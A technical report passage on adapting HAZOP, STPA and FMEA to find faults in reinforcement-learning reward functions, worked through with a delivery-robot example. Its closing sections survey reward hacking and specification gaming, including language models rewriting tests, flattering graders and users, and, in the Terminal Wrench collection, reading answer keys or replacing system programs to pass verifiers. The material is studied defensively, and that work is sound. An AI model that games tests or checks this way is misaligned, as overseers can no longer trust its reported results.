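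HAZOP–UML partly replaces judgement with a formal model. The analyst draws the robot's tasks in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software and systems. The diagrams contain conditions, messages and changes of state, and the method defines what the guide words mean for each. In one case, the robot is a walker that helps patients stand up, and it should be in front of the patient before she stands. Applying the guide word NO to this condition gives a scenario in which she tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and she may fall. The task has nine conditions and six guide words apply to each, so the analyst considers 54 deviations.

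A reward term also contains a condition. For instance, "if the robot touches a person, deduct 5" depends on software that detects the touch. In HAZOP–UML, OTHER THAN means that the software judges a condition true when it is false, or the reverse. This helps a team check the signal, but not decide whether touching a person was the right condition to penalise.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* changes the nodes as well as the words. Its method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels, and the paper illustrates them with an underwater vehicle that must find a dock and steer into it:

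- The system level covers the user, the hardware and the transmission of data. Here, NO combined with "action" describes a vehicle that does nothing while the current carries it into an unsafe area. One cause is missing camera data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.
- The machine-learning lifecycle level covers the steps that produce the model, including data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings. At this level, a wrong label can lower the accuracy of the vehicle's object detector.
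- The inner level covers the layers of the neural network, where an unsuitable setting may cause the network to lose information from the image.

HILLS gives some existing guide words new meanings. MORE and LESS refer to amounts of data, and PART OF can mean an incomplete definition or setting. It also adds WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED and INCAPABLE. PERTURBED means that an attacker has altered the data, and INCAPABLE means that nobody can label part of it.

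The underwater vehicle project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's movements, so it must have had a reward, but the paper omits the planner for lack of space and analyses only perception. A reward function would fit at the lifecycle level because engineers also define it before training, and the new meaning of PART OF would suit it well. The paper also notes that choosing guide words is subjective. Experts may use different words for the same cause, and the proposed method for linking findings across levels works only if the words are identical.

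*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) proposes a family of methods called X-HAZOP, including an ethical version, EHAZOP, which defines deviations relative to what users expect. LESS, for example, means that a function or characteristic of the system is less than the user expects. A robot can therefore deviate even if it works exactly as its designers planned. This baseline suits a reward analysis better than the standard's does, although users' expectations are only part of the intent.

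EHAZOP's nodes are the robot's functions, its physical design, its degree of autonomy and other requirements. A team could use these to find outcomes that have no reward term. For example, pedestrians may expect a delivery robot to give way. Asking what happens if it gives way LESS than they expect would lead the team to consider the frightened pedestrian, whom none of the robot's four reward terms covers.

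### The number of combinations

HAZOP is often criticised for producing more combinations than anyone can work through. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* includes counts from three robot projects. The table adds together the paper's figures for two kinds of diagram. A deviation counts as "interpreted" if the analyst found a meaning for it.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Leading to a recommendation | Hazards found |
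|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot arm for workshops (PHRIENDS) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Robotic walker for patients (MIRAS) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Factory robot that carries boxes of parts (SAPHARI) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, and the paper concludes that no combinatorial explosion occurred. The analyst found a meaning for about 45% of the combinations in PHRIENDS but only 6% in SAPHARI. SAPHARI still had the longest list of hazards, so the share of meaningful combinations is a poor guide to how many hazards a study finds.

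Applying guide words to computer vision took far more effort. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied them to the whole path from a light source to a vision algorithm, which they described with 52 parameters, such as the texture of an object or the exposure time of the camera. They used 17 guide words, including new ones for space and time such as CLOSE and FASTER. The grid had 884 cells, but the list had 947 entries because one cell can have several meanings. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in *ERCIM News* that nine experts took a year to produce the list. By 2023, when Zendel completed his dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, it had more than 1,000 entries.

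The list covers difficult images for testing vision systems, not rewards, but it provides unusually good evidence that guide words can find real problems. Six experts picked out the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of images. They then looked for these hazards in three public test sets and marked where they appeared. The set with the most hazards contained 76 of them. Zendel and colleagues ran six algorithms on the images and found that, for every algorithm on every test set, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. The results for one set were erratic because more than half of its correct distances were missing. The experts also marked the areas by eye, so they may have noticed difficult spots that they would have found without the list. A similar test for rewards would involve training systems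 on a flawed reward and counting how many of the behaviours on the worksheet appeared.

The delivery robot's 90 questions are manageable. A reward with 20 terms would produce 360 questions. The slowest of the three HAZOP–UML studies covered nearly 1,000 deviations in less than half a month, or at least 12 an hour if half a month means 80 working hours. At that pace, one analyst could answer 360 questions in at most about 30 hours, though questions about rewards could well take longer.

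Interactions between terms are a bigger problem, because designers apply guide words to one node at a time. The blocked robot's incentive to hit someone depends on the time charge, the collision penalty, the ending rule and, until the designers repair it, the progress bonus. Twenty terms form 190 pairs, so applying nine guide words to every pair would take 1,710 prompts, without covering any combination of three terms. It is more practical to use the guide words to find suspicious behaviours and then calculate the full return for each, since the return includes all the terms.

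### Dependence on the team

Each of the three HAZOP–UML studies had a different analyst: an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student. Differences between the analysts or between the robots might explain some of the gap between 45% and 6%. No two analysts studied the same robot, so the two effects can't be separated using these counts. A colleague revised the analysts' work, and robotics experts checked the results.

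Menon and Rainer tried EHAZOP in a workshop on an assistive robot, with five participants from ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis. The group ran out of time before finishing the guide words, but still named hazards that a British standard on robot ethics does not list, such as the erosion of a user's confidence. All five thought the discussion after the guide words was the most useful part, and participants believed they would have missed several hazards without the method. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the guide words helped or whether five people from different fields would have found the same hazards in an ordinary conversation.

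Haugen and Rausand warn of teams in which a few members dominate and of designers who defend their own work. A reward team is likely to face the second problem, because the person who wrote the reward function has the most reason to explain a finding away. That person still has to attend, since nobody else may know how the code measures each term, but someone else should lead. The delivery robot's team could also include an engineer who knows its sensors, someone who has trained such systems, and someone who can speak for pedestrians.

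To limit the influence of any one person, the CV-HAZOP team had at least three people examine each part of the system separately, then compare and discuss their entries. The robot's designers could do the same by having several people fill in the 45 cells alone before the first meeting. If the lists differed greatly, the designers would know that their findings depended heavily on who took part, and they could invite more people before training started.

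## Analysing the training loop with STPA and FMEA

A team that relies on guide words can miss faults between nodes, or in the people and software around the specification. In STPA, analysts start with the harms they want to prevent and work back through everything that controls the system. In FMEA, they start with the ways each part could fail and work forward to the effects of each failure. Engineers developed both methods for other kinds of system, so using them on a reward function takes some adaptation.

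STPA is based on the idea that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Thomas (2018) illustrates this with the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The plane's software checked for two signs of a landing: at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane touched down in a crosswind on one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not come on for 4 seconds and reverse thrust did not start for 9, by which time the plane was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as specified, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

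The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) tells analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe or that the requirements are correct. A wrong reward function is the same kind of fault as an incorrect requirement, so STPA, unlike HAZOP, needs no change of baseline to deal with it.

### Losses and hazards

The analysis starts with losses, meaning harm to anything that the people concerned value. Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control the release but not the wind that carries the material towards a city.

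For the delivery robot, the losses might be injury to a person, a late or missing parcel, and damage to property. The hazards could be that the robot moves at full speed close to people, that it keeps driving without getting the parcel to the customer, or that it stops where it blocks the way. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must slow down near people". Leveson and Thomas recommend at most seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it hides the condition the designers need to prevent.

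Because none of these hazards refers to a reward term, a team can list them before anyone has chosen the terms. The list will then include dangers that no term covers.

The analysts also decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas suggest including the parts that the designers have some control over. In their study of three AI systems, Rismani and colleagues drew each boundary around the system's development and use instead of around the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. For a reward analysis, the boundary would include the whole training process.

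### Drawing the loop

Next, the analysts draw a control structure, in which a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of that process. At Warsaw, the software's process model wrongly represented the plane as still in the air.

Training the delivery robot involves four controllers, including the grader, which here is the program that turns sensor readings into rewards.

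| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Grader and training algorithm | The specification and the training settings | Average return, recordings of trips |
| Grader | The policy, by way of the training algorithm | Rewards and the end of the episode | Sensor readings from the street |
| Training algorithm | Policy | Changes to the network's parameters | States, actions and rewards |
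| Policy | Robot and its surroundings | Driving commands | Camera and position data |

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the reward as feedback from the environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from feedback by purpose: controllers give control actions to achieve a goal. The reward carries the designers' goal to the policy, so it makes sense to treat it as a control action. A team that treats it as feedback instead will usually reach the same scenarios, because a later step covers missing or delayed feedback.

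The table shows that if the designer looks only at the average return, a faulty grader corrupts the feedback as well as the control action. A policy that learns to exploit the fault raises the return, which looks like progress to the designer. OpenAI's circling boat outscored human players, so its score alone would have suggested success. Somebody therefore has to watch the recordings, a requirement that does not come from any single reward term.

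### Four ways a reward can be unsafe

The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities:

- the controller does not give the control action;
- it gives the action when doing so is harmful;
- it gives the action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops the action too soon or applies it for too long.

Only actions that have a duration can stop too soon or last too long. Giving a harmful action includes giving too much or too little of an action, or giving it in the wrong direction.

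Every entry must also state the context. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller gives the brake command during a normal takeoff. The same command is right during a landing, and designers would never have included a command that was dangerous in every context. Stating the context is also useful for rewards, since most reward terms are sensible in the situation the designer had in mind.

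The table below applies the four types to the delivery robot's grader. This application is original to this report, and Leveson and Thomas do not discuss reward functions.

| Type | Unsafe case | Behaviour that training could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The grader gives no penalty when a cyclist swerves to avoid the robot and falls without touching it | Cutting across cyclists to save time |
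| Given when harmful | The grader gives 0.1 points per metre while the robot crosses a road against a red light | Ignoring traffic lights |
| Wrong timing or order | The grader ends the episode on delivery before the software has confirmed a contact with the customer | Driving into the customer's shins at the handover |
| Stopped too soon | The grader stops scoring at delivery, while the robot is still on the doorstep | None in particular, because nothing the robot does afterwards affects its score |

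The red-light case shows how considering an action in context can reveal a bad incentive. Suppose the crossing is halfway along the route and the light stays red for 30 seconds. A robot that waits earns 18.7 points, and one that crosses at once earns 19. If a car wrecks the robot on the crossing and the episode runs to its time limit, the robot keeps 5 points for progress but loses 6 in time penalties, so it ends with −1. Crossing at once therefore scores better on average if the chance of being wrecked is below 1.5%. Making drivers brake hard does not change the score.

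At the doorstep, the fault is that the delivery signal arrives before the collision signal. Suppose the contact software needs half a second to confirm that the robot has touched someone. Delivery ends the episode immediately, so the 5-point penalty for bumping the customer is never applied. If braking gently takes one extra second, the robot loses 0.01 points, so the rough arrival scores slightly higher. The delivery bonus, the collision penalty and the ending rule each look reasonable alone.

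Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them. An analyst can still miss individual cases. For example, one who never considers traffic lights can fill in all four rows and miss the case at the crossing.

### From unsafe rewards to requirements

For each unsafe control action, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how it could arise. They also consider how a correct control action could fail to take effect. Rismani and colleagues suggest that analysts can usually find at least two to five scenarios for each unsafe action. Pairing the robot's four reward terms with the four types of unsafe control action gives at most 16 prompts, compared with 90 guide-word questions, but the scenarios add enough items to close much of that gap.

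The doorstep collision could have several causes. The designer might have assumed that customers stand back from the robot. The engineer who wrote the contact software might not have known that delivery ends the episode. Or the grader might check for delivery before it checks for contact.

The penalty could also arrive but have too little effect. Some training software clips rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, which would reduce both the 5-point penalty and the 10-point delivery bonus to 1 point. A reviewer who reads only the reward function would miss this, because the clipping happens inside the training algorithm.

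In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for this work, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so reviewers can look for gaps.

The last step turns scenarios into requirements. In the doorstep example, the grader must finish checking for contact before it ends an episode, and the training software must report any change it makes to a reward. An engineer can test both requirements in minutes, without training a policy, by feeding a recorded bump into the grader and tracing the reward it produces through the training software.

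### RL-STPA and the drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues developed RL-STPA for existing policies. They argue that ordinary STPA is hard to apply to a neural network because its control logic is spread across the network, and analysing every combination of state and action would take too much computation. They instead train one policy for the whole task and then test it on parts of that task.

Their example is a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The researchers trained it for 20 million time steps, then divided successful flights by phase into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Analysts can also find subtasks by asking experts or by grouping states in which the network behaves similarly.

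The published results concern obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point the same distance away on the other side. The researchers then change the conditions and measure how the policy performs. RL-STPA provides for tests with noisy sensors, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles, but the paper presents results only for wind and different arrangements of trees.

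| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. These percentages are rough because the researchers describe only 20 runs per condition. Eleven successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 32% and 77%, so the results don't establish that the drone does worse in 18 m/s wind than in 9 m/s wind. The drop from still air to 9 m/s is much too large to be chance.

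The researchers sorted the drone's failures into the four types of unsafe action. It could fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there was none, react too late, or avoid the obstacle with too little force. They attributed most of the failures at 9 m/s to the wrong amount of force. In their table, they list this under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas Leveson and Thomas would count it as giving a harmful action. The difference causes no problem here, but two teams that used the categories this differently could not easily compare their lists.

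The researchers then added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level, because the drone had too little experience of wind, and changed the reward to penalise it for coming within the minimum distance, because it flew too close to trees. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so it is unclear whether either change worked. They conclude that the original drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles of unvarying size. That conclusion is generous, because the drone failed one run in 20 at that speed and broke the minimum distance even in still air.

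RL-STPA as a whole requires a trained agent, but part of it could have helped before training. In their first step, which requires no policy, the researchers wrote down the 0.25-metre limit as a safety constraint. Comparing that constraint with the reward function might have revealed the weak or missing penalty before the first 20 million time steps. The weakness in wind is different because it concerns the training conditions and depends on what the policy learned.

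### Including development in the analysis

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. Its summary table lists only two that modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Developers choose the reward function during development, so an analysis of operation alone would show the effects of a faulty one but not the decision that caused them.

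DeepSTPA is a version of STPA that adds control loops for preparing the training environment, training the model and evaluating it. It also divides the neural network into layers. For an automatic emergency braking system that used reinforcement learning, DeepSTPA added "incomplete reward function design" to the unsafe actions listed in another group's ordinary STPA of such a system. This can happen, for example, when a developer forgets a secondary goal. DeepSTPA also added wrong training settings and network layers that extract too little information from the input.

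Qi and colleagues state that ordinary STPA cannot identify these faults unless the analyst models development. That limit depends on where the analyst draws the boundary, and other researchers have included development without a new method. The finding "incomplete reward function design" is also very general. It points to the reward but does not identify which goal is missing from the braking system's reward, so the team would still need the four types or the guide words to find it.

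The analysis ends with safety requirements, one of which is to add shaping rewards when ordinary rewards are too rare for the system to learn from. The delivery robot's faulty progress bonus is a shaping reward, so a team should check new requirements as carefully as the original reward. Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as partial and DeepSTPA as comprehensive but slower and more complex. They give no counts of hazards or hours to support these ratings.

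*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) widened the boundary further, to a whole AI company that uses a language-model agent for research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for this situation, and Mylius used STPA to identify additional causes that the argument would need to address. Some were technical, and others were conflicting business goals, staff without the authority to enforce a safety procedure, and missing feedback about whether a command had worked.

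The earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius started from it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much STPA adds. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. Still, similar causes can affect a reward function. A developer whose manager wants the score to rise has a reason to leave an inflated term in place, and reading the code will not reveal that motive.

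The usual objection to STPA is its cost. Mylius responds by citing a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That study concerned the reliability of online services, and the engineers could check their findings against a record of past incidents, which does not exist for a new reward function.

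### Failure modes and priority numbers

FMEA is simpler to learn. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the usual procedure. Analysts list the functions of a system or the steps of a process, and for each one they write down the failure modes, meaning the ways it can go wrong. They record the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10. They record the cause and score how likely it is to occur. Then they record any checks that could reveal the failure and score detection, where 1 means that someone will almost certainly notice and 10 means that almost nobody will. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

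$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

The team deals with the highest numbers first.

The function of each term in a reward function is to reward or penalise a particular event. The following table uses invented scores to rank three failures of the delivery robot's specification.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
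|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader pays in full for a dented parcel | Customer complains | No term for damage | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |
| The grader pays for the same metre repeatedly | Robot drives back and forth, and the parcel is very late | No deduction for moving away | 5 | 9 | 2 | 90 |
| The grader charges more for waiting than for a collision | Robot hits someone when the pavement is blocked | A collision stops the time charge | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

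Injuring a pedestrian ranks last, below denting a parcel. Multiplying the scores causes this because they are ordinal, meaning they put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The team could give the dented parcel a severity of 2 and the late parcel a severity of 4, and leave the injury at 10. The order of severity would stay the same, but the priority numbers would become 72, 72 and 80, moving the injury from last place to first. The ranking is a poor basis for deciding what to repair because it can reverse when the scores change but the order of severity does not.

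Occurrence is the hardest score to estimate before training. Engineers can look up how often similar pumps or brakes have failed, but for a reward function they have to guess whether training will discover the behaviour and how often the situation will arise in use. A policy that has learned to drive back and forth may do it on nearly every trip, while one that never learns to won't do it at all. The occurrence score should therefore be close to 10 or close to 1, which makes the priority number about 100 or about 10. A cautious score of 5 would give a priority number of 50, which fits neither case.

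The detection score depends on what the designers look at. The score is 2 in the table because anyone who watches a recording will notice a robot driving back and forth. Designers who look only at the average return would see an improvement, so for them the score would be 10 and the priority number would be 450.

FMEA also treats each failure separately, even though repairing the progress bonus makes the blocked-pavement collision more likely. If this raises the collision's occurrence score from 2 to 6, its priority number triples to 240. The team therefore has to rescore the whole table after each repair.

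The team could use a simpler ranking that avoids the multiplication. They would sort failures by severity, calculate how each one scores, and within each severity level put first those that score better than the intended trip. This calculation replaces much of the guesswork about occurrence, but it can't show whether the system will learn the behaviour in training.

### Both methods on one development process

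*Beyond the ML Model* comes closest to a side-by-side trial of FMEA and STPA in machine-learning development. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists who use text-to-image models and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or release them. The lead researcher then applied both methods to three stages: filtering the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product to plan a video. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

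| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals do not mean that the methods are equally thorough, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and the researchers describe several of the lists as incomplete.

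With both methods, the lead researcher noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the filtered data might serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers knew of no wide public discussion of this problem. Only the STPA list included failures between teams, such as the people responsible for safety delivering their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. FMEA produced detailed lists of how each filter could do too little, too much or something unintended.

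The same person led both analyses of every stage, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering. They checked the results against published work but could not check whether the new failures would really happen. Neither analysis covered the model's internal design or any reward function. The study therefore shows that analysts can use both methods on machine learning without changing them, and that the two lists contain different kinds of failure, but it does not show how many real faults either method would catch.

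### Choosing a method

*STPA Primer* attributes older techniques' focus on component failures to their origins in reliability theory, whereas STPA also covers design flaws and unsafe interactions between working components. By that account, STPA suits reward functions better than FMEA does, because a wrong reward usually involves no broken part. But the primer was written to teach STPA, so it may favour that method. HAZOP can also expose a wrong design once the team changes the baseline.

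HAZOP is well suited to a specification that is already written down and has few terms. The team needs no diagram, and the guide words make it question every number. HAZOP is weaker when the danger comes from the order of signals, the training software, or people who don't share information.

STPA is worth the extra work when several programs or teams shape the reward, when designers adjust it during training, or when people could suffer harms that no reward term covers. It can also start earliest, since the losses and hazards don't depend on the reward.

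FMEA is most useful for tracking failures that a team has already found, with a cause, a check and a planned repair listed for each. It also suits parts with a known history, such as a contact sensor that misses a certain share of light touches. Its priority number is the least useful part for a reward function.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary. *Beyond the ML Model* recommends starting with STPA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing one part. It also recommends that the people who run a particular process carry out the FMEA, and that people with a view of the whole system carry out the STPA. The delivery robot's designers could list the hazards and draw the loop before choosing any rewards, then apply guide words to the finished specification and record the results in an FMEA table sorted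 by severity.

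## Checking against lists of known failure types

HAZOP, STPA and FMEA take their prompts from the design under review. A team can also take prompts from past failures, which researchers have collected and sorted into types. For each type, the team asks what an instance would look like in its own specification and writes down either the instance or the reason there is none.

When a listed failure type doesn't apply, the reason is worth recording because it can stop being true. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It stored litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, so that each item earned several fish. The delivery robot can't split one success into several because the first delivery ends the episode. If its designers later let it carry several parcels per trip, that reason will no longer hold, and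 someone will need to check whether the robot could collect two bonuses for the same parcel.

### Side effects, gaming and Goodhart's law

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes two types of failure that later lists often repeat. A negative side effect is damage that the reward function does not penalise, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer. Reward hacking is getting reward without doing the intended task. For example, a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might switch off its cameras.

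*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes both specification and robustness problems. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a performance score that it never sees. A problem is one of specification if the two differ and one of robustness if they match. A reviewer can apply the same test to a list of failures and set aside those that changing the reward would not fix.

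Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. The delivery robot could show all of them:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing luck. If the designers train 20 policies and keep the one that scores best on a few test trips, the winner probably met unusually empty streets.
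- **Extremal:** a relation that holds in the normal range breaks down at extreme values. Metres moved towards the goal usually indicate progress, but 300 such metres on a 100-metre route do not.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal occur together, but producing one does not produce the other. Robots that deliver parcels stand on doorsteps, yet standing on a doorstep delivers nothing.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim exploits the measure. If late parcels earn a refund, a customer might delay confirming receipt.

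### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards by how they differ from the true one. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, since accelerating raises emissions. A reward with the wrong weights includes both aims but penalises acceleration too lightly. One with the wrong concept (an "ontological" misspecification) measures average speed instead of commuting time. One with the wrong scope measures speed only on highways, so optimising it can push congestion onto local streets.

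The researchers built nine faulty rewards, or proxies, in four simulated environments. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents with the true reward. The table's last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and whether their behaviour changed suddenly.

| Environment | Proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
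| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
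| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The speed proxy shows how a sudden change can happen. The trained policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. With small networks, these cars merged and slowed the traffic slightly. With larger ones, they stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck. Parking a car can raise the average because the other cars don't have to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If they slow to 18 to admit one more, the average over all 20 is 18. If the last car stays parked, the others stay at 20 and the average is 19.

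Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and wrong concepts in three of four. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to give reliable rates, and whether one of the five harmful cases overall counts as a failure depends on whose intent is used. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The paper counts this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though another patient might prefer it.

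The verdicts also depend on how the researchers measured capability. They mainly varied the size of the network, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In Riverraid, the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did not become a problem as the network grew. But when they trained an agent for longer on a proxy with this fault, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where reward hacking occurred. Designers therefore can't rule out reward hacking by checking that a reward function's scores rise and fall with good behaviour on ordinary trips.

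### Later evidence on capability

These agents were small, and one network that the researchers used as a trusted baseline had a single hidden layer of four units. In a survey of later evidence from language models, Wang and colleagues report that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows along a predictable curve as optimisation gets stronger. Later studies found a similar pattern with other training methods. The survey also cites evidence that larger models flatter users more, because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

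So the general direction has held up, at least for language models. The study that found the predictable curves varied the amount of optimisation, while Pan and colleagues, who found sudden drops, mainly varied network size, so the results don't necessarily conflict. More capability did not always hurt, since larger networks in Riverraid did better on both the proxy that penalised shooting and the true score.

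In a review before training, a clean pilot run is weak evidence that the reward function is sound. A small test policy may never learn that parking on the ramp earns reward, so the team should keep that behaviour on its list when it moves to a larger network.

### Means treated as ends

A designer may reward a step towards the goal as if the step were wanted for itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small error of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour. They write *r* for the true reward in a state and *V*<sub>\*</sub> for the state's value, which measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there on, relative to its average. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

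$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. β is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. The waiting state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds at each step only with a small probability ε. The agent then reaches an intermediate state, which gives −1 and where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward *M* and sends the agent back to the waiting state. Under the best policy, the agent keeps moving. Under the worst, it stays in the intermediate state and receives −1 per step for ever.

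To see the effect in numbers, take *M* = 100 and ε = 1/98. A full round lasts 100 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. The intermediate state has a value of about 97, counting the waiting state as 0. With β = 0.05, the proxy there is

$$0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 97 \approx 3.9$$

and at the goal it is still about 100. A full round now earns about 104 proxy points in 100 steps, or 1.04 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 3.9 per step. Training on this proxy favours the worst policy, although the proxy is 95% true reward.

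Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, once *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They identify two warning signs that apply more widely: the agent can rarely reach the states with high reward, and it can often revisit states that are useful but unrewarding. The delivery robot shows both, since it can deliver only once per episode but can cover the same metre many times. Rewards learned from human choices can have the same fault, because people often choose a step because of what it leads to.

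### Collections of examples

A team may recognise a fault more easily from a concrete case than from the abstract types above. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind combined several scattered lists of cases into one in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post, put the total at around 60. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A reader's comment under a forum copy of Krakovna's post describes another case, in which an agent practised inside a learned simulation of a video game and found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing.

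Readers also submit examples, so the list reflects what people noticed and thought worth sending in. Krakovna wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A delivery robot that unnerves pedestrians would probably not qualify, although its designers would want to know about the problem.

Recent collections mostly concern language models. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the model exploits:

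- **Features** of the output that tend to go with high scores. For example, a model pads its answers because longer ones score better.
- **Representations**, meaning shortcuts that the score can't tell from real work. A model may guess the right answer and invent the reasoning.
- **The evaluator.** A model can word its output to win approval from the AI system that grades it.
- **The environment** around the task, such as the tests a program must pass, which a model may rewrite.

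The survey presents these as stages that models reach as they become more capable. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, use a similar set of categories but warn against reading it as a scale of severity. They combined eleven public datasets under six headings. Their main test used 5,021 items: 2,261 for gaming the style of an output, 1,976 for gaming an evaluation, 407 for deception, 334 for tampering with the reward and 43 for exploiting the environment. Sycophancy, the sixth heading, appears only in separate multiple-choice questions. The counts include clean examples as well as hacks, and they depend on which datasets were available, so they don't show how common each type is.

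*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of hacks of computing tasks. Each task comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether the model has succeeded. The researchers told three AI models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. They confirmed 331 of the 1,860 tasks as hackable and recorded 3,632 successful hacks.

| Category | Hacks | What the model did |
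|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Kept to the wording of the task but not its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the verifier's code or the answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or altered system programs |
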